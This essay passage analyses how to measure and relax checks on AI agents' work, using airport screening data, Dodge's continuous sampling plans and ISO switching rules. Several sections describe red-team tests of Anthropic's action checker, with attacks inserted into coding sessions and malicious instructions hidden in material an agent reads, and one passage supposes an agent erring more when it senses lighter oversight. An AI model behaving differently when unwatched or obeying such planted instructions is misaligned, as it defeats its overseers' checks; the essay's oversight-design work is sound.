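*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. The data covered four years at one European airport and included about 1.2 million planted images and almost 1,200 covert tests.

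Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test. Planted images can therefore show which screeners are better, or whether a team is getting worse. But they probably overstate how many real threats the team would catch, because screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found with planted images. The covert tests are also an imperfect standard, because the airport decided what to hide and how difficult to make each test.

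One reason for the gap may be that some planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem mostly affected loose items in trays, where 65% of the images were unconvincing, compared with 8% for bags.

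These flaws seem to have a fairly small effect. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to 83 other screeners, who more easily spotted threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Using a model, they estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate on planted images only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

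Screeners' familiarity with the images could be a bigger problem. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images, the airport replaced at least a tenth of them a year, and an average screener saw 345 planted images every six months. The measured detection probability can therefore rise even if screeners are no better at detection, just as a recorded error rate can fall even if the system hasn't improved. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when scores approach 90%.

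### Cost, gaming and resentment

The extra checking takes little work. At the airport in that study, 2.9% of bags carried a planted image. Making and updating the images takes more work. For an AI agent's output, someone would have to write plausible errors and be certain of removing them, since a contract with a planted error must never reach the customer.

Judging individuals takes more planted errors than many offices could supply. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects skill rather than luck. Reliability reached 70% after about 100 images per screener, if the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences for anyone, which took 214 images on average. A clerk who checks 1,000 entries a month, of which 2% are planted, would need almost eleven months to see that many planted entries.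 A manager who wants only the team's average can pool everyone's results and get it much sooner.

Screeners may also look for whatever gives planted images away because their scores have consequences. In the European Union, those who score too low must retrain, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for it. Reviewers in the same office could also warn each other about that week's planted errors. Buser and colleagues don't want threat images to replace covert tests, partly because a screener may wrongly relax about a bag once the screen tells her it contained no fictional threat. Covert tests also cover more of the job, such as hand searches of bags and pat-downs.

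The evidence on resentment is mixed. For *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) observed guards at an Italian airport for 13 months, and reports that a change to the threat-image system had unplanned effects that could increase the guards' resistance. The guards already felt that managers wanted speed, while they themselves wanted security. In one inspection, they had to screen four complicated bags in under 30 seconds without stopping the belt, and a guard complained that the job was not a race. Yet almost all the guards preferred the X-ray screen to the other posts, despite the risk of missing a threat image, because it kept them away from angry passengers.

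Screeners in the research that Becker and colleagues cite said that the images made the work more engaging. American screeners seem to have liked video surveillance less, and many compared it to Big Brother, according to Curtis Chan of Boston College. Perhaps people accept a test of the task more readily than a camera that catches them reading a newspaper. An employer can avoid much of the resentment, and most of the incentive to cheat, by telling reviewers about the planted errors in advance and using the results only to evaluate the team as a whole.

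### Two reviewers, one batch

A manager can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. He has two people check the same batch separately and compares their lists. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests that she catches 40% of errors. If her 20 errors are 40% of the total, the batch contained

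30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together the reviewers found 38 different errors, so about 12 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

The method assumes that an error one reviewer has found is no easier than average for the other to catch, but the same errors are usually easy for both. Suppose a batch contains 80 errors, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each of the 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the 40 hard ones. Each reviewer will find about 32 errors, and about 20 will be on both lists, so the formula will give an estimate of about 51. If both reviewers have misunderstood the same tax rule, neither will list the entries that break it, and the estimate won't include any of them.

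Anthropic's experiment with planted commands can be used to test the method, because the true number of dangerous commands was known. If the testers are one reviewer and the automated checker is the other, the formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 commands, instead of the actual 1,053. The formula is much further off on the number that matters, which is how many commands got past both. It implies 35, and the real number was 110.

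The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on names, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many each one misses. So the manager should give both reviewers the same instructions and keep each from seeing the other's list. A second reviewer doubles the work for every output she checks, but she only needs to check a random sample to measure detection.

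Evidence that double review catches more errors is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double review reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't.

### Replacing people with an automated checker

An automated checker can examine every output and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker's success rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. Using such a checker can raise the checking rate to 100%, but it doesn't guarantee a high detection probability, because the checker may still miss errors that matter.

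Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated checker in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. The gap remained at every level of severity tested.

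These rates cover only sessions that had already been flagged, so they don't measure how often Claude Code does harm overall. They may not even show which mode is safer. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

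Users also chose their mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, where a mistake would count as serious. If many users already worked this way in the spring, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions even if people were the better reviewers.

The grading could favour the automated checker too. Anthropic had found in March that most of the checker's misses came from wrongly concluding that the user had consented. A similar model grading the same session might make the same mistake and record no unrequested harm. To check this, people could grade a random sample of sessions from each mode without knowing which mode each one came from.

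### What automated checkers miss

Anthropic also had outside companies test the checker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got through. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic says readers should not take 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to get past the checker.

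The other test had a better result but is weaker evidence of how well the checker works. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the checker on. But even with permission checks bypassed, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the checker had almost nothing to catch.

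Checkers may do worst on the errors that the agent itself is likely to make. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, in which the developers of a chemistry agent built on GPT-4 reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from its flawed ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much better, but a better checker can still share the agent's misunderstandings.

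*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions isn't the same as reviewing another model's work, and the models tested are now old. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model from another company can serve as an independent reviewer.

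### Correcting the checker with a small human audit

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method behind the earlier invoice example, in which a small random audit corrected a checker's count. Suppose a checker flags 1.5% of all outputs. People then examine 1,000 outputs chosen at random, of which the checker flagged 14, and find 22 errors. The checker's count was too low by 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is

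1.5% + (2.2% − 1.4%) = 2.3%.

How much the checker helps depends on how often it agrees with people about particular outputs. The sample might look like this:

| | People found an error | People found no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flagged it | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Checker did not flag it | 10 | 976 | 986 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

The checker and the people disagree about 12 outputs. On these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 1.6% to 3.0%. The human audit alone would give an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The checker therefore adds as much precision as auditing another 800 outputs by hand.

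A bad checker can make the estimate less precise. If only 4 of its 14 flags were real errors, its labels would differ from people's on 28 outputs. The corrected estimate would still be 2.3%, but the interval would be wider than if the company had ignored the checker.

The correction assumes that the auditors' judgements are correct. If they notice only 80% of errors, the estimate should be 2.3% / 0.8, or about 2.9%. The company needs to plant known errors to measure that detection rate. The auditors also shouldn't see the checker's flags before they decide, because they may simply accept its results, and the audit will then appear to confirm that the checker is accurate.

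### Who checks the checker?

People look at what an automated checker flags and ignore what it passes, so the checker's record can become misleading in the same way as an agent's. If a company audits fewer of the passed items because it has found few errors in them, it will find even fewer, and the checker will seem to have improved.

Complaints make this worse because they concern only one kind of mistake. Users know immediately when the checker blocks a harmless command, and may complain, but a dangerous command that it allows may do damage that nobody notices. A developer who adjusts the checker in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient.

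Counting blocked actions doesn't help much either. At Gusto, which uses Anthropic's checker, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure would also be 10% if most of the blocked actions were harmless, or if the checker missed as many dangerous actions as it stopped.

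Adding a second AI checker helps to the extent that it misses different errors from the first, but someone still has to find out what both miss. Some checks don't rely on a model's judgement. For example, software can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, and Ding and colleagues argue in their survey that automated research is easiest to trust where such a check exists. Most work has no such check. Outsiders often can't check the work themselves, because only 38% of the 24 research systems in the survey had released the logs or settings needed to reproduce a run, although 83% had released their code.

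Planted errors work well for testing automated checkers, without the risk that human reviewers will resent the test or warn their colleagues. A company can test a checker on thousands of planted errors overnight and repeat the test whenever the agent or the checker changes. It should withhold some of the errors from the checker's developers, as Apollo did, because a checker trained on the test errors may learn to catch those and few others.

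The people who audit the checker also need testing, and their task is harder than the original one because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In the sample above, people found errors in 2.2% of all outputs but in only 1% of those the checker had passed. As the checker improves, the remaining errors will become even rarer.

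## How far should checking be relaxed, and what should restore it?

The rarer errors become, the more checks it takes to find one. Eventually, checking everything costs more than letting the errors through. For the same reason, Moray and Inagaki's ideal observer would rarely look at a reliable instrument. But a manager who cuts the checks also loses the evidence that could later show he was wrong.

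### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself if

true error rate × detection probability × loss per error > cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong invoice costs the company $500, the clerk notices 80% of the errors in the invoices she checks, and each check costs $5. A check saves as much as it costs, on average, when the error rate is 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%. At 1%, it saves an average of $4, which is less than it costs. At 5%, it saves $20.

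The threshold also depends on how much a mistake in each output would cost. At an error rate of 1%, an invoice is worth checking if a mistake in it would cost more than $625, so the clerk could stop checking small invoices and keep checking large ones.

The rule can mislead a manager whose reviewer misses many errors. Suppose the agent is wrong 4% of the time and the clerk catches only 20% of its errors. She then finds an error in just 0.8% of her checks, which is too few to justify their cost. If she caught 80%, each check would save $16 on average, so the manager should improve the checking instead of stopping it. He needs to measure what share of the errors she catches before he decides that checks aren't worth the money.

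### A belief that nothing corrects

Suppose the manager correctly believes that the agent's error rate is 1%, and stops all checks. Some months later, several suppliers change the layout of their invoices and the rate rises to 5%. Checking would now save $15 per invoice after costs, or $15,000 a month for an office that handles 1,000 invoices a month. If the errors are silent, the manager will go on believing the rate is 1% and see no reason to resume checking.

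Economists have studied a similar problem in how shops set prices. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses between a few prices and learns how well each one sells only by charging it. Trying a price that looks worse costs money now, but may reveal that it is better. A seller who values present profits above future ones will eventually stop experimenting. If the better price sells badly at first, he may settle on the worse one for good, even though he made the best decision he could at each step with the information he had.

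Luck can mislead the manager in the same way. Suppose the true error rate is 3%, so that checking is worthwhile, and he decides to stop if the first 50 checks find nothing. If each check has an 80% chance of catching an error that is there, he has about a 30% chance of finding nothing. He is then worse off than the shopkeeper, who keeps learning about the price he charges, because the manager learns nothing from unchecked invoices. The shopkeeper model also assumes that customers' tastes stay the same, whereas an agent's error rate can change, so a correct belief about it can become false.

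A small random audit prevents this, and in the example it takes little work. The manager has the clerk check 50 random invoices a month and returns to full checking if two months of audits (100 checks) find three or more errors. The audits would trigger full checking by chance about 5% of the time if the error rate were 1%, and 77% of the time if it were 5%.

While the error rate is 1%, each check costs $1 more than it saves, so the audit loses $600 a year. It also raises a false alarm about once every three and a half years, and the month of unnecessary full checking that follows adds about $270 a year, for a total of about $870. At an error rate of 5%, he loses about $14,000 for every month that he leaves the other 950 invoices unchecked. The audit therefore pays for itself if, at that error rate, it makes him return to full checking one month sooner once every sixteen years.

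Learning about an agent by checking its work is more valuable when the agent has more work left to do. If the company will replace the agent next week, the manager has little reason to learn more about it.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories needed a rule for relaxing and restoring checks long before anyone used AI agents. Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published one in 1943. A later paper from the same laboratory, *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), describes it as a plan for items that come off a production line one at a time. It has two steps:

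1. Check every item until *i* items in a row show no defect.
2. Then check only a random fraction *f* of the items. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

The average share checked can be calculated from one cycle, which runs from one return to full checking to the next. Let *q* be the chance that a checked item shows no defect. A noticed defect sends the inspector from sampling back to step 1 only if at least *i* clean items came just before it, which has probability *q*ⁱ. A cycle therefore contains 1/*q*ⁱ noticed defects on average. Noticing each one takes an average of 1/(1 − *q*) checks, so a cycle averages 1/[(1 − *q*) × *q*ⁱ] checks.

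The last 1/(1 − *q*) of those checks, on average, take place during sampling, when each check corresponds to 1/*f* items produced. During full checking, each check corresponds to one item. Dividing the checks by the items produced gives

share checked = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *q*ⁱ].

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the same formula, using Dodge's own derivation from the expected length of each step.

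Suppose *i* is 100, *f* is 5%, 1% of the items are defective and the inspector notices every defect. An average cycle has about 173 checks during full checking and 100 during sampling, which covers 2,000 items. The inspector therefore checks 273 of every 2,173 items, or 12.6%.

If she notices only 40% of the defects, the average share checked falls to 7.3%, because each defect she misses counts as a clean item. She therefore completes a run of 100 sooner and stays in the sampling step longer.

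The table compares the two inspectors at several error rates, assuming that they correct every error they notice.

| True error rate | Share checked if she notices every error | Errors let through, per 10,000 outputs | Share checked if she notices 40% | Errors let through, per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 9 | 5.2% | 10 |
| 1% | 12.6% | 87 | 7.3% | 97 |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 150 | 12.6% | 237 |
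| 5% | 89.9% | 51 | 28.4% | 443 |

With perfect detection, the number of errors let through rises to about 150 in 10,000 as the process gets worse, then falls because the added errors trigger much more checking. Dodge designed his plans around this ceiling, which lets a manufacturer promise a level of quality without knowing the defect rate. Other combinations of *i* and *f* have the same ceiling. For example, an inspector who samples 10% of items needs only about 72 defect-free items in a row. At 40% detection there is no useful ceiling, because even checking every item misses 60% of the errors.

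The fraction *f* also determines how much damage is likely before anyone responds. Each error has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so on average 19 errors get through before the inspector catches one, whether they take a day or a year to occur. If the inspector notices 40% of the errors in the sample, the average is 49. At $500 per error, the average loss is $9,500 in the first case and $24,500 in the second, so a manager who can't afford such a loss should sample a larger share.

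### One error or two?

Returning to full checking after a single error makes the workload unpredictable, which Hryniewicz calls the plan's weakest point. At an error rate of 1%, the office with 1,000 invoices a month would have to return to full checking about every two months and would need someone available to do it.

Dodge and his colleague Mary Torrey proposed a gentler version in 1951. After one defect, the inspector continues sampling and returns to full checking only if she finds another within the next *k* sampled items, where *k* is usually equal to *i*. If *k* is 100 and she notices every defect, she finds a second within those 100 items about 10% of the time at an error rate of 0.1%, 63% of the time at 1%, and more than 99% of the time at 5%. An isolated error by a good system therefore usually doesn't trigger full checking, while a defect from a bad system usually does. In a further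 version, she also checks the next four items after the first defect, which reduces the risk of responding slowly to a sudden decline.

Yuri Belyaev's 1975 plan is stricter. The inspector starts with *i* checks to make. Each check lowers the number remaining by one, each defect raises it by *i*, and she begins sampling only when it reaches zero. If *i* is 100 and she finds defects in more than 1% of items, the number remaining tends to grow. Sooner or later she will start checking every item and never return to sampling. This seems a sensible way to treat an agent that is not good enough, though in practice somebody would replace it long before then.

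### When the error rate depends on the checks

Dodge's calculation assumes statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* to mean that each item has the same chance of being defective, and that one item's condition tells you nothing about another's. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without this assumption, but the ceiling is different.

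The new ceiling is much higher. It is

(1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*),

which is 19/120, or 15.8%, for the plan in the table, compared with 1.5% under statistical control. To reach it, the process would have to produce 100 perfect items during full checking and then nothing but defects until the inspector caught one. With 5% sampling, she catches the 20th on average, so 19 defects get through in every 120 items. Hryniewicz reports that a later author compared such a process to an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector, and that critics consider the case hardly realistic.

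It is somewhat more realistic for an AI agent, which could behave differently if it could tell when people were checking everything. An office can create the same pattern without deception. If managers give an agent harder work as soon as it has earned lighter checks, its error rate rises just when fewer people are looking. Returning to full checking for each new kind of work solves this, but keeping the fraction *f* secret doesn't.

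### Switching rules for batches

Buyers of manufactured goods usually inspect whole batches and accept or reject each one on the basis of a sample. The main international standard for this, ISO 2859-1, descends from an American military standard, MIL-STD 105, according to Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*. It has rules for making inspection stricter or more lenient as results come in. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises those that applied before this year's revision:

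| Current inspection | Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | To tightened | The buyer rejects 2 of 5 or fewer batches in a row |
| Tightened | To normal | The buyer accepts 5 batches in a row |
| Tightened | Inspection stops | The buyer rejects 5 batches |
| Normal | To reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced | To normal | The buyer rejects 1 batch |

In acceptance sampling, a buyer reduces inspection only after a long series of good batches and ends the reduction after one bad batch. The buyer may also stop accepting batches based on samples until the producer has improved the process. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to suspend it and find the cause of the failure, since more checking can't fix every problem.

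According to a document from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the rules count only a batch's first inspection, so a producer can't erase a rejection by repairing the batch and resubmitting it. Similarly, if an agent gets an invoice right on the second attempt, its record should still show the failed first attempt.

The 2026 edition adds a further relaxation, called skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer accepts some batches without looking at them. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO 2859-1*, which reproduces part of the final draft, the ten preceding batches must all have met set criteria, and the producer must also have a satisfactory system of quality control. Even for the most trusted producer, the buyer still inspects about two batches in five, chosen at random, and examines only a sample from each.

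The standard can also be used outside factories. The draft lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things people can inspect this way, and a day's invoice entries would make a natural batch. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) also requires users to apply the rules separately to each producer and each production process, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the standard to AI agents.

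### What counts as the same agent?

A factory process changes when somebody replaces a machine or a supplier, and the staff usually know about it. An AI agent can change when its developer updates the model, or when somebody edits its instructions or gives it a new tool. The work can change too, as it did when the suppliers altered their invoices. After any of these changes, the old record no longer describes the current process.

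The cautious response is to keep a separate record for each version of the agent and return to full checking after each update. Under Dodge's plan, each return to full checking takes about 173 checks and costs about $865 if the new version has a 1% error rate and the clerk notices every error. The restart is a fairly weak test, because an agent with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of producing 100 clean outputs at the first attempt. But a badly broken version would have almost no chance of doing so.

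Frequent updates make the long-run averages less useful. In simulations by Mayureesawan, the formula for the share checked was a very good approximation for production runs of at least 2,000 items. An office that handles 1,000 invoices a month would never reach 2,000 with one version if the developer updated the model every month.

A company can reduce the checking needed after an update by running the new version on last month's invoices and comparing its entries with the old version's. If the two agree on 970 out of 1,000, the clerk needs to examine only the other 30 to learn whether the update made the entries more or less accurate. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, or problems with kinds of work that didn't come up last month.

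Separate records for different kinds of work also become expensive. Three versions and four kinds of work make twelve records, and 300 clean checks for each would cost $18,000. Most offices will have to combine some of them. It seems reasonable to combine records for similar work where mistakes would do little harm, and to keep separate records wherever a mistake could be serious.

### Errors that come in clusters

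Under Dodge's plan, an inspector who finds an error checks the items that come next. This works if errors are evenly spread or if the process has got worse and stayed worse. But AI agents can also make the same mistake many times in a row and then stop. Suppose an agent misreads one supplier's new layout and gets 20 consecutive invoices wrong. An inspector who samples 5% has a 64% chance of examining at least one of them. If the first one she catches is the last of the 20, she will check the next 100 invoices, which may all be correct, while the other 19 wrong ones remain in the accounts.

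Derman and colleagues changed what the inspector does after she finds a defect. She samples one item from each group of 1/*f* items, such as one from every 20. If that item is defective, she either rejects the whole group or checks all of it, depending on the version of the plan. An office can check further back because it still has the agent's old work. After finding a wrong invoice, the clerk can check everything the agent has entered from that supplier since she last confirmed that its entries were correct.

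Because errors cluster, an agent's error-free run should also include a reasonable mix of work, not just a hundred invoices from one familiar supplier, before its checks are relaxed.

### Evidence that expires

A record can also go out of date for reasons nobody has noticed. One safeguard is to ignore old checks. Suppose the manager counts only the last six months of audits, at 50 checks a month. If the clerk has found no errors in those 300 checks and notices 80% of the errors she examines, he can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%. The next table shows how that limit changes if he stops auditing.

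| Months without an audit | Clean checks that still count | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 250 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0 | No limit |

Less checking makes a system look better in the loop described at the start, but under this rule it weakens the record. After one month, the highest plausible error rate is already above 1.25%, the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. The manager who stopped checking at 1% would soon have to start again, even though he had received no complaints.

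He can also use the record to decide how much the agent may do without review. After *n* clean checks, the highest plausible share of checks that would reveal an error is about 3/*n*. A check pays if that share multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of checking. Without review, the agent should therefore handle only invoices on which a mistake would cost less than

cost of a check × *n* / 3.

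After 300 checks that cost $5 each and find no errors, the limit is $500. If the audits stop, the limit falls to $250 after three months, and after six months the clerk must check everything. One noticed error among the 300 checks would lower the limit from $500 to about $310.

This is stricter than the cost rule because it uses the highest plausible error rate instead of the most likely one. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only about a 30% chance of getting through 300 checks without a noticed error, so the manager will often restrict it unnecessarily, and fully checking its work wastes $3 per invoice. He could reasonably accept less than 95% confidence when the possible loss is a few hundred dollars. If a loss could ruin the company, he should set a fixed limit and not raise it, however good the agent's record is.

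Six months is an arbitrary choice. The period should be shorter if the work or the agent changes quickly, but a shorter period leaves fewer checks to count unless the clerk does more each month. The record should still start afresh after a known update, because otherwise the old version's results would take six months to expire.

A minimum audit rate is always necessary. Managers can set it both as a share of outputs, to limit how many errors get through before they find one, and as a number of checks per month, to keep the record informative. In a small office, the monthly number will usually require more checks than the share does.

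### Handing the work back

These rules control how often people check, but the formulas assume that people's ability to spot errors stays the same. One way to maintain that ability is to have people occasionally do the work themselves. Engineers call a system adaptive if it can pass tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in the same kind of simulated cockpit as the 1993 experiments. In the second of three half-hour sessions, some people took over the gauges from the software for ten minutes, then went back to supervising it. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. It made little difference whether everyone in a group took over or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

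The ten minutes may have helped in several ways. People had to respond to every fault themselves, so they saw faults much more often than when they were waiting for the software to miss one. They may also have formed a habit of looking at the gauges, or welcomed the change. The experiment followed them for less than an hour after the handover, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

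In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured the brain activity of students in a similar simulation and used it to decide when the students should take over the joystick task. Each student had a counterpart who received the same changes at the same times, regardless of the counterpart's own brain activity. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, students who had to press a button for each ten seconds of automation managed resources worse than their counterparts and reported a heavier workload.

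These results are consistent with the 1996 experiment. Bailey and colleagues compared ways of timing the changes, and both groups had the same amount of manual work. The students also took over the joystick, while the task they supervised stayed automated. A reviewer probably needs practice at the particular work she supervises.

In the invoice office, the clerk could enter 20 randomly chosen invoices a month herself before seeing the agent's version. She would keep her skill, and the manager would get 20 checks that the agent's answers could not have influenced. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations rotate reviewers and protect their knowledge of the work. Nobody seems to have tested how much of either people who supervise AI agents need.

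### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

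Awareness is a weak protection against automation bias, given the evidence that instructions alone do not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. The article doesn't set a checking rate or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for monitoring the system throughout its life after sale, and to systematically collect and analyse performance data, including data from customers. This could work well if the data came from random audits, but the article does not require them, and complaints would leave out errors that customers did not notice.

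Neither duty applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that only enters supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would still decide how often to check it.
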